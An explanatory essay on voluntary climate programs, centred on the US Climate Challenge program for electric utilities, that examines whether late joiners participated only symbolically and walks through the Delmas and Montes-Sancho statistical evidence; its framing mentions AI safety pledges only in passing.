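# Early and late joiners in voluntary climate programs, and whether AI safety pledges follow the same pattern

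## What joining a voluntary climate program involves, and when joining is only symbolic

In a voluntary climate program, firms promise cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that no law requires. A government usually runs or endorses the program. These programs are one type of voluntary environmental agreement; others cover issues such as toxic chemicals, waste and energy use. Such agreements spread widely in the 1990s. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) put their number at more than 300 in the European Union and around 200 in the United States.

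Early joiners sign at a program's launch, and late joiners sign afterwards. Researchers have long suspected that late joiners do less. The best-known evidence comes from Climate Challenge, a US Department of Energy program for electric utilities. Companies that signed at its launch in 1995 cut their emissions by more than non-members did, while later signers did not. Whether late joiners do less is now also a question for the safety pledges that AI companies have signed since 2023.

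A hypothetical utility that burns mostly coal signs its agreement with the department in the spring and announces it in its annual report. It keeps running the same plants on the same coal and makes the investments it had already planned. Once a year, its public affairs office fills in the program's form. Over the next few years, the company's emissions fall by 2 percent because an old boiler reached the end of its life, and the company reports the drop as progress under the program.

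An outsider can't tell from what a company publishes whether it did anything because it joined the program, even when its report is accurate and its emissions fell. Researchers often prefer the emission rate (carbon dioxide per unit of output, which for a utility means per megawatt-hour generated) to total emissions, since a utility that sells more power will usually emit more. But the rate doesn't help much here, because closing an old boiler can lower it too, whether or not joining prompted the closure.

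### What members promise and what they get

Joining usually means signing an agreement, measuring emissions, setting a goal and reporting on it. In Climate Challenge, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe it, each utility agreed to reduce, avoid or sequester (store away) greenhouse gases, report its actions every year, and confer with the department from time to time about its progress. The department set no limit on emissions. Each utility decided how much to promise for 2000 and in how much detail. It could keep the promise by running its plants more efficiently, switching to fuels with less carbon, or generating more from renewable and nuclear sources.

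Programs commonly let members choose their own goals. In Climate Wise, a program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for industrial firms, members also set their own targets and then sent regulators an action plan, according to *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001). The EPA's 33/50 program had firmer goals. The agency invited 1,300 companies to plan cuts in 17 high-priority toxic chemicals, and the program was named for its goals of a 33 percent cut by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995.

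Rewards vary with the kind of program. Delmas and Terlaak distinguish public voluntary programs, in which a regulator writes the terms and firms sign up, from negotiated agreements, in which regulators and industry bargain over targets. Public voluntary programs mostly offer recognition and technical help. Climate Wise members, for example, got advice from the EPA and praise they could use in their marketing, and makers of office equipment that met the Energy Star criteria could put the logo on their products.

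Negotiated agreements can offer a more valuable benefit, relief from regulation. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2005. In return, the government signaled that it would hold off on an energy tax. Industry had also bargained the target down from the government's initial 25 percent. Firms sometimes also get relief from rules already in force. Under the EPA's Project XL, Intel accepted one cap on air emissions for a whole facility instead of separate limits for each source, which avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year.

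Most programs do not penalize members that miss their goals. A Climate Challenge utility that missed its goal faced no penalty. Department officials reviewed the annual reports, but the utilities wrote them, and the founding memorandum let any member quit "without penalty and without being subject to remedies at law or equity." Few programs were much stricter. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, cites a review of 61 programs, mostly American. Two thirds of them did not require members to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements. A program without such requirements cannot catch the invented utility, because the utility has not broken any rule.

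A member may still cut emissions because regulators are watching it or because the cuts save money. But joining requires so little that outsiders can infer very little about a firm from its membership.

### Three choices, and two ways to ride free

The classic account of why firms hold back is economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work on groups that try to produce a shared benefit. If voluntary emissions cuts persuade a government to drop a carbon tax, every utility escapes the tax, including those that cut nothing. Each firm is therefore tempted to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts without sharing the cost. In Olson's account, a firm either cooperates or free rides.

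Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that this leaves out a choice. A firm can stay out and free ride, join and do the work (substantive participation), or join and not do the work (symbolic participation).

Symbolic members avoid the criticism that firms can face for staying out. Nine months after the Climate Challenge launch, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly for failing to join the program. A signature and some paperwork might have spared the company that particular complaint. Symbolic members share in whatever the industry as a whole gains, and they also get the good reputation that comes with membership. They do a different kind of harm than firms that stay out, because they are harder to count and their presence makes membership less valuable to the members who are doing the work.

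In this literature, "free rider" can mean a firm inside a program or one outside it. An EPA workshop agenda lists a paper by Delmas and Montes-Sancho on voluntary agreements with the subtitle "Are Late Joiners the Free Riders?", where the suspected free riders are members. That usage is reasonable, since a firm that joins only symbolically is still free riding.

For measurement, participation is substantive if a member improves more than comparable non-members after joining, and symbolic if it doesn't. These definitions depend on results, not motives, so a utility that tried hard and failed counts as symbolic along with one that never tried. If comparable utilities outside the program also cut their emissions by 2 percent, the invented utility's participation is symbolic despite its own 2 percent cut.

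### What researchers expected of latecomers

The suspicion about late joiners is older than climate programs and comes from the sociology of organizations. It starts from the idea of legitimacy, the general belief among regulators, customers and the public that a firm behaves properly. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and programs because law, public opinion and the professions expect a proper organization to have them. A company sets up a research and development unit partly because serious companies have one, and the unit brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it does any good.

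Meyer and Rowan argued that when these expected structures get in the way of efficient work, organizations resort to decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy while leaving everyday practice unchanged. The invented utility, for example, signs the agreement and files the annual form but runs its furnaces as before. Decoupling lasts because both insiders and outsiders assume good faith and do not inspect very closely. Delmas and Montes-Sancho quote the management scholar Christine Oliver, who wrote in 1991 that "the appearance rather than the fact of conformity" is often presumed to be enough.

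Tolbert and Zucker introduced timing into the theory with their 1983 study of civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with formal rules for hiring officials. In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's summary, the first governments to adopt the reform had real needs that it met, while later ones adopted it because others had. The reasoning is that at first nobody expects an organization to have the new practice, so only those with a use for it adopt it. As the practice becomes normal, organizations without it start to look odd. Later adopters then adopt it to avoid looking odd, and the outward form alone is enough for that.

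In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) tested a version of this using surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 US hospitals that had the chance to adopt total quality management, a method for steadily improving an organization's routines. Early adopters adapted the method to their own needs and aimed at efficiency, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it. This is good evidence that motives for adopting a practice shift as it spreads. It is weaker evidence that later adopters only pretended to change, since a hospital that copies the standard version may still change how its wards run.

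The theory may not fully carry over to climate pledges. A hospital has to adopt something like quality management to get its benefits, but a utility can build a more efficient plant without signing anything. Delmas and Montes-Sancho themselves note that if firms can get the improvement outside the agreement, even the first to join must want some of the social reward.

Pressure is a harder problem for the theory, because Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests that decoupling is more common where outside expectations are strong. If the firms that sign at launch are under the most pressure, early joiners could be the ones whose membership is only symbolic. Much depends on the kind of pressure. Firms will behave differently when a regulator requires them to sign and then checks their emissions than when the public only reads the list of members.

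### What a one-point gap can mean

Suppose that a program's members and non-members, as groups, each start out emitting 100 million tonnes a year. Over five years, members cut their emissions by 5 percent, to 95 million tonnes, and non-members cut theirs by 4 percent, to 96 million. By the end, the program appears to be saving one million tonnes a year.

That reading depends on the figures being accurate. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite work by Kim and Lyon showing that firms were strategic in what they voluntarily told the US government about their greenhouse gas cuts, and that the reported cuts may be no more than greenwash. Their own study of the 33/50 program used the toxic emissions data that firms must report by law. If the members' 5 percent comes from voluntary reports and the non-members' 4 percent from another source, the gap may only reflect a difference in how the data were collected.

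Suppose both figures are right. The program's effect on its members is the difference between what they did and what they would have done had they not joined, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers usually use the non-members' 4 percent cut as a stand-in. If members would have cut by 5 percent anyway, because they too had old boilers to close, the program achieved nothing among them. If they would have cut by only 2 percent, it achieved three points. The correction can be large in real programs. The IPCC reports a Dutch estimate that between 25 and 50 percent of the energy savings in manufacturing came from the country's voluntary agreements and the measures supporting them. At that ratio, policy would account for 1.25 to 2.5 points of a 5 percent cut.

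Non-members are a poor comparison group for members because firms choose whether to join a voluntary program, a problem known as self-selection. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih discuss this problem for Climate Wise and a federal emissions registry. They note that the decision to take part may not be random and may be related to the outcomes researchers want to measure. Suppose members cut emissions by 5 percent and non-members by 4 percent, both during the program and in the five years before it. The one-point gap then existed before the program, so the program deserves no credit for it.

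The IPCC considers error in this direction common, since the best performers are often the ones who join. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, similarly argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate how well these programs work. But the error can also run the other way. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite studies in which dirtier firms were more eager to join because they had more reputational damage to repair. If such firms would have cut by only 2 percent on their own, the program's effect would be three points, even though the gap between joiners and non-joiners is only one point.

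Self-selection also affects timing, because firms choose when to join. If the cleanest and keenest companies sign first, early joiners will look better than late joiners even if signing changed nobody's behavior. A customer can still use the joining date to guess which members will deliver, but an official can't use it to judge whether getting firms to sign sooner would make them cut emissions more.

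Spillover, the effect of a program on firms that did not join it, biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making the program look less effective than it is. Suppose that without the program both groups would have cut emissions by 2 percent. The program teaches its members cheaper ways to save energy, and they cut 5 percent. Non-members learn these methods at conferences and from engineers who change jobs, and they cut 4 percent. The program has then saved three million tonnes among members and two million among non-members, but comparing the two groups would credit it with only one million of those five. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, therefore separate the effect of participating, which is one point here, from the effect of the program, which is three points for members and two for everyone else.

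Lyon and Maxwell (2007) went further in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, arguing that after the early phases of even a successful program it may be impossible to detect any difference between members and non-members. *Evaluating Voluntary Measures with Treatment Spillovers* (2011) reports results that fit this argument from the Coal Combustion Products Partnership, a voluntary program for the ash and other residues of burning coal. The program looks like a failure in the usual comparison of partners with non-partners, but the same results are consistent with success once spillovers to non-partners are taken into account.

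A late joiner that signs in a program's third year may already have picked up the useful methods before joining. Its emissions would then fall before it joined and level off afterwards, so by the usual comparison it would look like a symbolic member. Anyone who wants to call its membership symbolic has to look at what the firm did before it signed.

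## 1993–1999: the Climate Challenge program and who joined it early or late

Investor-owned electric utilities file detailed accounts with federal regulators every year, whether or not they join a voluntary program. Researchers can therefore examine utilities before they joined Climate Challenge, and compare those that signed at the launch with those that signed later and those that never did.

### From an energy tax to a voluntary program

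The Climate Challenge program grew out of a failed energy tax. Soon after taking office in 1993, President Bill Clinton proposed the "Btu tax," a levy on non-renewable energy based on its heat content in British thermal units. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Using Free Markets to Spur Energy Efficiency* (1993), the tax would have raised revenue, reduced the deficit and put more of the environmental cost of energy into its price. The White House turned to it because Robert Byrd, a powerful senator from coal-rich West Virginia, would not support a carbon tax, according to Osaka's *After decades of failed climate bills, it's worth asking*. The House passed the Btu tax, but it never became law.

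On October 19, 1993, Clinton announced the Climate Change Action Plan, a set of nearly fifty mostly voluntary measures meant to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. That meant cutting about 100 million metric tons a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington In Search of Solutions* (1993), which noted that industry had feared mandates. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby against greenhouse gas regulation whose members included utilities, applauded the reliance on voluntary initiatives in its October 1993 *Climate Watch Bulletin*. While officials were still drafting the plan, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that many environmental groups had wanted mandatory measures and were disappointed by the voluntary approach and by concessions to the utilities.

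Electric utilities had reason to worry about regulation. Burning fossil fuels for power produced about 40 percent of US carbon dioxide emissions in 1998. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that the administration was also looking into tradable credits, a system in which firms that exceed an emissions cap buy credits from firms that stay below theirs. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of shareholder-owned utilities, helped create Climate Challenge to show that the industry could cut emissions without a law. A year into the program, the institute's president, Tom Kuhn, told the press that a voluntary approach was "the way to go" and that the industry would keep opposing government mandates. The Department of Energy itself wrote on the program's website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation."

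Heo, Krutilla and Good (2009), in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, think the threat of regulation that the utilities were trying to head off was fairly weak. They describe Climate Challenge as the administration's response to losing the tax. Future climate regulation still looked possible, they write, but binding caps were unlikely in the near term and emissions taxes even less likely. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put more weight on the industry's fear. The two accounts are compatible, since a government without the votes for a tax needed some climate policy achievement, and the utilities were willing to help provide one. But a weak threat gives firms less reason to take expensive measures, which affects how much anyone should have expected from the members.

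### What a utility signed

On Earth Day 1994, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary signed a memorandum of understanding with the heads of the utility trade associations and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large federal power company. The memorandum set out the program's principles. Utilities with more than 50,000 customers then negotiated individual "participation accords" with the Department of Energy, while smaller ones sent letters of commitment. Members made commitments for 2000 and reported on them annually. They faced no penalty for falling short and could leave at any time.

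Heo and colleagues list the six kinds of promise on offer, of which a utility had to choose at least one:

- cut greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount below their 1990 level
- cut emissions to their 1990 level
- reach a stated level of emissions per kilowatt-hour
- cut emissions by, or to, some other stated level
- carry out or pay for specific projects
- contribute a stated amount to an industry initiative

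Only the first two options committed a utility to the program's national goal of 1990 emission levels. A utility could keep a promise about emissions per kilowatt-hour while its total emissions grew, as long as its sales grew faster. It could also keep a promise about projects regardless of what happened at its other plants. Utilities did not have to meet any conditions to join.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted enforceable limits, reviewed more than a quarter of the agreements, including those of all the companies that reported the largest reductions. NRDC's *Reported “Reductions,” Rising Emissions* (2001) found only four that promised to bring the whole company's emissions back to 1990 levels or lower: those of Cinergy, Niagara Mohawk, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District and the Salt River Project.

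Most of the other promises that NRDC examined described things the companies were already doing. Texas Utilities promised to keep running its Comanche Peak nuclear plant as a base load plant, meaning one that runs more or less constantly. General Public Utilities' program for its Shawville coal plant consisted of jobs such as replacing feedwater heaters and boiler controls, which an aging plant needs anyway to maintain its output. Southern California Edison listed an energy-saving program for its customers that had begun years earlier and that the customers paid for through their rates. Even new efforts could be tiny. TVA put its share of the benefit from an industry forestry program at 50,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, about what its power plants emitted in five hours.

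NRDC was arguing a position, and some of the promises it dismissed may have had an effect. Several companies, including Duke Energy and Entergy, agreed to get more output from their nuclear plants by improving the plants' availability, and managers might try harder to do this after signing a promise. Still, a utility could keep every promise in its agreement and remain a symbolic member, because comparable non-members were also maintaining their boilers and running their reactors.

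The government also offered little in return, mostly technical assistance, information and public recognition. Heo and colleagues add that Congress restricted the funding, which made it hard for the department to meet its commitments. The most valuable potential benefit was the department's suggestion that utilities might be able to count their reductions as "credit" against any future mandatory requirements.

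Credit of this kind matters most to a firm that acts early. Suppose two utilities each emit 100 units, and one cuts to 80 while the other does nothing. If a new law then requires every utility to cut its current emissions by 10 percent, the one that acted early has to reach 72, while the one that waited only has to reach 90. Officially recording the first cut offered some protection against this penalty, since a later law might recognize it.

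### The ceremony and those who came after it

More than 800 utilities pledged in 1994 to cooperate with the administration's goal, which was easier than signing an agreement. The first 13 to sign were all publicly owned, according to *Utilities Volunteer to Clear the Air* (*Public Utilities Fortnightly*, 1995). They included Seattle City Light, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, Sacramento and Salt River. NRDC later credited the last two, along with two other companies, with promising emissions at or below 1990 levels. *Progress of a policy experiment* (*Electricity Journal*, 1995) reports on a telephone survey of utilities that were considering joining. Most saw potential for significant reductions but worried about growing demand for power, deregulation and competition, which they could not control.

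The program officially launched in March 1995 at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore. Delmas and Montes-Sancho count the utilities that enrolled there as early joiners. These utilities had spent over a year negotiating with the department over the program's rules and the contents of each agreement, so they had helped write the terms that late joiners signed.

Utilities had signed 124 agreements by the time the program ended in 2000. Eighteen of them came after the ceremony: seven at the end of 1995, one in 1996, eight in 1997 and two in 1998. That leaves 106 from the launch, which fits the department's own count. *Climate challenge electricity utility voluntary actions to reduce greenhouse gas emissions* (1996), a paper from its fossil energy office and a consulting firm, gives a total of 114 by February 1996. Only about one agreement in seven was late, and more than a third of the late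 ones came within the first year.

By then, the 114 agreements covered more than 60 percent of the industry's 1990 capacity and carbon dioxide emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that in October 1996 the department put its members' pledges for 2000 at over 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent, about 45 percent of all the cuts the United States had promised. That share is consistent with the Action Plan's target of roughly 100 million tons. But many of the pledges measured savings against what the utility said it would otherwise have emitted. A utility could claim a large saving by keeping a reactor running if it said it would otherwise have shut the reactor and burned coal.

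### What separated early joiners, late joiners and non-members

Delmas and Montes-Sancho first analyzed which characteristics were associated with joining early, joining late or staying out, then used the results to estimate what happened to emissions. Their sample is 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61 percent of US electricity from 1995 to 2000. Of these, 62 joined early, 21 joined late and 49 never joined. Publicly owned utilities such as Sacramento's are missing because they did not file the federal form that supplied much of the data.

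The first stage is a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how likely a firm with given characteristics is to fall into each of several groups. One group, here the non-members, serves as the baseline. For early joiners the model takes the form

ln(P(early) / P(non-member)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The fraction on the left is the odds of joining early rather than staying out. The x's are characteristics of the firm and its state, and the b's are coefficients estimated from the data. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the odds, raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁. This multiplier is the odds ratio, and a value of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference. A similar equation compares late joiners with non-members.

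Membership of the Edison Electric Institute, for example, has a coefficient of 0.881, which multiplies the odds of signing at the launch rather than staying out by about 2.4 (e^0.881). If a utility outside the institute had odds of 1 to 1, an otherwise identical member would have odds of 2.4 to 1. If signing at the launch and staying out were the only two options, the member would sign about 71 percent of the time.

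The table converts the main coefficients into odds ratios. Institute membership and market prominence are yes-or-no characteristics. For the others, the ratio shows the effect of a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ), which is 22 points for the politicians' scores and 20 percentage points for the share of fossil fuel. Brackets mark ratios that chance could easily have produced (not significant even at the 10 percent level).

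| Characteristic | Early joiner rather than non-member | Late joiner rather than non-member | Early joiner rather than late joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State politicians' environmental votes | 1.4 | (0.9) | 1.5 |
| Regulatory expenses | 1.3 | (0.9) | 1.5 |
| Trade association member | 2.4 | (1.1) | 2.2 |
| Among the top four sellers in a state | 2.8 | (0.8) | 3.4 |
| Spending on air pollution controls | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
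| Share of power from fossil fuel | (1.0) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The politicians' scores come from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. Utilities in states whose delegations scored higher were more likely to sign at the launch. So were utilities with high regulatory expenses, which are fees and the cost of cases before regulatory commissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho take this spending as a sign of dependence on regulators, whose approval a utility needs to change its rates or open a plant. Of the early joiners' traits, this one has the weakest evidence, because the difference between early joiners and non-members is significant only at the 10 percent level.

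Compared with nonmembers, trade association members had more than twice the odds of joining early rather than staying out or joining late, which is unsurprising because their association had helped design the program. Market prominence has the largest odds ratios in the table. However, a utility counted as prominent if it was among the four biggest sellers in a state to households, businesses or industry, and 83 percent of the yearly records in the sample meet that definition. The result therefore mostly shows that the few less visible companies rarely signed at the launch.

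Spending on air pollution controls is the only characteristic in the table that separates all three groups. Early joiners spent the most and late joiners the least, with non-members in between. With the other characteristics held constant, late joiners also drew less of their power from fossil fuel than either other group. Both early and late joiners had more subsidiaries and were more efficient producers than non-members, though the table leaves out these two traits.

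An earlier version of the study by Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured environmental effort as the share of operating expenses that went to environmental protection of all kinds, including water pollution and noise. Late joiners spent a smaller share than non-members by that measure too. The result therefore holds with both measures of spending, although the two versions cover nearly the same companies.

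The spending figures are limited evidence of climate effort because they cover pollution controls such as scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke, dust-catching equipment, tall smokestacks and monitoring devices. Hardly any of these lower carbon dioxide. Much of the spending may not have been voluntary either, because the Clean Air Act's acid rain program imposed sulfur limits on 110 power plants in 21 states from January 1995. A utility may have spent little on scrubbers because it was careless or because it burned gas, which contains almost no sulfur. The model controls for fossil fuel use but does not separate gas from coal.

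Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the early joiners as having invested before the program began, but the first stage of their analysis uses data from 1994 to 1998, lagged by one year. For a company that signed in March 1995, only the 1994 figures strictly predate its signature. Power plant equipment lasts for decades and a utility's standing in its industry changes slowly, so the ranking in 1994 was probably similar to the ranking over the whole period. But some of the apparent causes of joining early could be things that companies did after they joined.

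The study also has few late joiners. Its model uses 638 observations, but these are yearly records of the same 132 companies. Repeated records can make results look more certain than they are, and the study does not mention adjusting for them. A holding company could sign once for several subsidiaries, so the 21 late joiners reflect at most 18 separate decisions, and fewer if any publicly owned utilities signed late. A few unusual companies could therefore change the study's description of late joiners.

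### Why this changes the older theory

The older theory, from research on civil service reform and hospital management, was that early adopters wanted the practical benefits of a new practice and later ones adopted it under social pressure. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell described early adopters as "free from the 'iron cage' of isomorphic pressures," meaning pressure on organizations to become like one another. In Climate Challenge, the companies that signed first were the ones under pressure. They dealt with greener politicians, depended more on regulators, and had a trade association that was promoting the program. Late joiners did not differ clearly from non-members on any of these measures.

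The difference probably lies in what the firms were adopting. A utility could burn less coal without joining the program, so the only benefits unique to joining were political, such as a public record of participation and a better argument against regulation. It makes sense that the firms most exposed to politics joined first.

If outside pressure encourages firms to adopt policies for show, as Meyer and Rowan's work suggests, it is unclear why the firms under the most pressure would be the ones to act on them. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that visible firms with close ties to regulators face more scrutiny, so someone is more likely to check whether they kept their promises. They also suggest that early joiners wanted rivals to follow them, and that a company can hardly persuade rivals to bear a cost it is visibly avoiding. Researchers have offered a similar account of the chemical industry's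 Responsible Care program, in which firms that had already invested in safety may have hoped to impose the expense on competitors.

The link between early joining and politicians' votes is reasonably clear, but two other measures of outside pressure, the share of state employees who worked for the environmental agency and the number of Sierra Club members per thousand residents, did not help predict which firms joined or when. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that utilities designed the program to ward off regulation and cared less about appeasing environmental groups. None of the measures records whether anyone checked up on a company, so the greater scrutiny of early joiners is an inference from their circumstances.

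### Reasons to join late

If late joiners were under no more political pressure than non-members, they must have had another reason to join. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first suggest that they wanted to avoid standing out. Once most large utilities had signed, a company that had not could look bad by comparison, especially if its environmental record was poor.

In December 1995, the Council on Economic Priorities listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters, citing its absence from Climate Challenge and its lack of a formal environmental policy. Joining the program and writing a policy were both paperwork, and neither would have changed what came out of the company's smokestacks.

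The episode shows that a non-member could attract bad publicity, but joining was not a reliable defense. In the headline of the trade press story about the list, Southern Company and Virginia Power's parent, Dominion Resources, dismissed the "worst polluter" allegations. NRDC names Southern among the utilities that made commitments under Climate Challenge, though it does not say when Southern signed. The first-stage results also give little support to the idea that fear of exposure drove late joining. Late joiners were not more prominent than non-members and did not operate in states with more environmentalists, as one would expect if that fear had been the cause.

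Late joiners may also have wanted to benefit from the reputation of the early joiners, who included many of the industry's best-known firms. The working-paper version of the study goes further and argues that some firms joined to avoid scrutiny, since staying out could lead critics to examine their records. On this view, a weak environmental record is a reason to join, which would explain why late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than the firms that never joined.

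These motives explain why a firm would sign, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho give separate reasons why it might then do nothing. One is that the program declared success in October 1996, so a firm that joined later could suppose that its own inaction would not endanger the program or draw attention. This cannot explain the seven companies or groups that signed at the end of 1995, before the announcement. Another reason is that the press loses interest in a program as it ages, so latecomers face less scrutiny.

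They also argue that cutting emissions was harder for latecomers, because a firm that has not yet begun has to make the largest changes to its equipment and routines. This is questionable, because companies usually make their cheapest improvements first, so a firm that had done little might have had more cheap ones left. Some companies may also have joined late only because of how the agreements were negotiated. The department negotiated with each large utility separately, and a company that signed nine months after the ceremony may have had lawyers who took longer.

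### An invented example of signing without cutting

Two invented utilities, Northfield and Southmoor, show how firms with the same costs can behave differently. Either can sign the agreement for $0.5 million, which covers negotiation and the annual forms. Membership brings each of them $4 million in legitimacy, through easier dealings with regulators and better publicity. Cutting emissions meaningfully would cost $5 million. If someone exposes a member that has cut nothing, that member loses $10 million in reputation and goodwill.

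A firm considers signing because legitimacy is worth more than the cost of signing, and $4 million against $0.5 million is an easy choice. Having signed, it cuts emissions only if

(chance of being checked × loss from exposure) + credit for registered cuts > cost of cutting.

The two firms differ only in their chance of being checked and the credit they expect. Northfield joins at the launch. It is prominent and has business before its regulators, so it has a 40 percent chance of being checked. It expects $2 million in credit under a future law for cuts it registers now. Southmoor joins in 1997, when interest has faded, and has a 10 percent chance of being checked. With little time left to register cuts before 2000, it expects only $0.5 million in credit.

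For Northfield, the left side is $4 million plus $2 million, which is more than $5 million, so it cuts emissions. For Southmoor, the left side is $1 million plus $0.5 million, so it signs and does nothing. Even after the expected loss from exposure, Southmoor is $2.5 million better off than if it had stayed out.

| | Northfield (early) | Southmoor (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from exposure | $4 million | $1 million |
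| Credit for registered cuts | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of cutting | $5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | sign and cut | sign only |

Northfield cuts because it pays, not because it is more virtuous than Southmoor. Without its credit, the total would fall to $4 million and cutting would no longer pay. Northfield would not sign for show either, because its expected loss from exposure plus the cost of signing would exceed the value of its legitimacy. A strong chance of inspection can therefore drive out symbolic members as well as reform them. Southmoor would start cutting only if its chance of being checked rose above 45 percent.

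The real program was probably less favorable than these numbers. The credit depended on a climate law that Heo and colleagues thought unlikely in the near term, and the department's review relied on members' own reports. Early and late joiners also differed in more than their chance of inspection and their credit, as the first-stage results show. If early joiners had cheaper cuts available, or had already planned cuts, they might have cut more than late joiners even if the inspection chance and credit were the same for both.

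### Why early joiners might put up with symbolic members

A company that pays for real emissions cuts has reason to resent members that don't, since they share its good reputation and make that reputation less valuable. Delmas and Montes-Sancho explain why early joiners tolerated such members by drawing on the management scholar Michael Lenox's 2006 work on how industries sustain self-regulation. Some members may accept symbolic behavior by others because their own continued participation keeps the institution going. They can benefit more from a program that covers nearly the whole industry with uneven effort than from a smaller one in which every member does its share.

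Early joiners of Climate Challenge had particular reason to think this way, because the program was meant to persuade the government that a law was unnecessary. To make that case, the industry had to show that the program covered most of its emissions, and a symbolic member helped with that as much as a diligent one. If the early joiners had left in protest, they would have drawn attention to the program's weakness and perhaps ended it, and they had the most to lose from the regulation that might have followed.

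The argument explains why early joiners stayed, but it explains less well why they needed the late joiners. By February 1996 the program already covered more than 60 percent of the industry's emissions, and at most ten more agreements followed. The department could have dropped members that did nothing, since under the agreements "either party may withdraw." But it was advertising how many members the program had, and removing any company would have lowered that number.

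## 1995–2010: whether early and late joiners of Climate Challenge cut their emissions

The Department of Energy could count Climate Challenge's members and add up their pledges, but neither number shows whether joining changed their emissions. Three groups of researchers studied this question using emissions data. Only one of them separated early joiners from late ones, so the claim that late joiners did nothing to cut their emissions depends heavily on its work.

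### The first evaluation

*Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000) evaluated the program's first years. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, it studied the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997 and found that members did not cut emissions significantly more than non-members. Heo and colleagues, who put the sample at 41 utilities, say it also found that members with larger pledged cuts increased their emissions more than non-members did.

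This may have an innocent explanation. Many utilities pledged savings relative to their expected emissions, so a fast-growing company could promise a large saving and still emit more every year. The size of a pledge may therefore have mostly reflected how fast a company was growing.

Two years was also a short time to find an effect, and Welch and colleagues urged caution for that reason. A utility that decided at the launch to replace a coal plant would probably not have had the new one running by 1997. Their data could also show little about late joiners, because ten of the eighteen late agreements date from 1997 or 1998.

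### How the second stage works

Delmas and Montes-Sancho used a longer period and a larger sample of 132 utilities. They first estimated each company's probabilities of joining early, joining late and staying out in each year. They then used these probabilities to explain the companies' emission rates from 1996 to 2000.

The study used each utility's estimated probability of joining instead of its actual membership because utilities chose whether to join. A utility might join because it has already decided to replace a coal plant with a gas plant, which will cut its emissions anyway. A probability calculated from the company's trade association membership, its size and the politics of its state does not depend on that private plan, so in principle it captures only the part of the decision to join that is unrelated to what the company already intended to do.

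The second-stage equation is

emission rate = a + b₁ × P(early) + b₂ × P(late) + controls + error

where P(early) and P(late) are the two probabilities and the emission rate is in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Non-members are the baseline, so b₁ is the difference between a company that was certain to join early and one that was certain to stay out. Few real companies are near either extreme. Take a utility with a 70 percent chance of joining early and a 10 percent chance of joining late, and another with chances of 30 and 20 percent. With the estimates below, the model puts the first company's rate about 0.21 tons lower than the second's, which is less than half of b₁.

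The controls are other things that could affect a company's emission rate:

- the share of its power that comes from fossil fuel
- its spending on air pollution controls
- the average age of its generating units
- the number of plants it owns
- any merger with an electric or gas utility
- state rules that require utilities to disclose their emissions or use renewable energy
- the year

The regression uses 638 yearly records, up to five per company. Because records from the same company resemble each other, the researchers preferred a random-effects model. This model includes an unexplained component for each company that stays the same from year to year, and it assumes this component is unrelated to the company's chance of joining.

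### What the estimates can and cannot show

The table gives the random-effects estimates. The 95 percent intervals are the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The last column gives each interval as a share of 0.69 tons, the average rate for the US electric industry in 1996. The figures for all members come from a separate regression that uses a single probability of joining.

| Group, compared with non-members | Coefficient | Standard error | 95 percent interval | Interval as a share of 0.69 |
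|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | −0.055 | 0.152 | −0.353 to +0.243 | −51% to +35% |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 | −0.839 to −0.133 | −122% to −19% |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | 0.223 | −0.243 to +0.631 | −35% to +91% |

Only the interval for early joiners excludes zero. A simpler regression that treats a company's yearly records as unrelated gives a similar pattern, with −0.544 for early joiners and +0.056 for late ones. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners participated substantively and late joiners were more likely to participate only symbolically.

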